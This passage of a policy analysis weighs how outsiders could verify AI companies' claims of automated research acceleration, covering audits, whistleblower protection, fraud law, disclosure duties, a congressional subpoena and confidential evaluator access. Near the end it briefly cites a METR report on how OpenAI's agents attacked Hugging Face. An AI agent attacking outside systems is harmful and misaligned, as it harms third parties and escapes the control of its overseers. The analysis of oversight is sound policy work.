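The Illinois audits could have the same weakness. If auditors check a company against its own framework, they will examine automation only as far as the framework covers it. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, but an engineer who reveals that people secretly helped with a supposedly automated project may be reporting neither.

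A company that exaggerates its automation to investors risks prosecution for fraud, as happened to the founder of Nate. Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold carries the same kind of legal risk if it is misleading. But fraud law punishes a false claim after someone has exposed it, and doesn't require a company to log human contributions or admit an auditor.

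OpenAI wants a law that would make companies publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement. This would fill an obvious gap, but a duty to publish is weaker than a duty to submit to an audit. OpenAI could meet a duty to publish by reporting its agents' running time and success rates, as it already does, without revealing who makes its research decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need a larger role, citing automated research as one reason.

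A quicker option is for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz supports. He thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report. Legislators could then see material that isn't public, though a single subpoena would cover only one company at one moment.

### Whether the public should have to trust the assessors

The argument for confidential access is that assessors might otherwise get no access. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows this information to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. The argument is particularly strong for automated research. If METR published exactly how Anthropic had doubled its pace, other companies might do the same, and METR would have helped spread the acceleration it worries about.

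Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. With access to the evidence, other scientists could draw their own conclusions, companies could learn from one another's safety work, and the public could tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra thinks most of the claims companies make about risk are still too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence.

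METR came much closer to this ideal in its August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It withheld its prompts and code but explained its methods in detail, and Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret the events about as well as METR can. An incident report is easier to publish than a training method because it gives competitors less to copy.

Confidential access is probably the only workable way to check acceleration at present. Assessors with that access have already found that Anthropic's public report gave too low an impression of it, which outside analysis could not have established. But METR's 80% figure deserves less confidence than one that other researchers have tried and failed to overturn.

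A company that claimed full automation would have less excuse for secrecy, because it could publish how often people intervened without revealing what any experiment was about.
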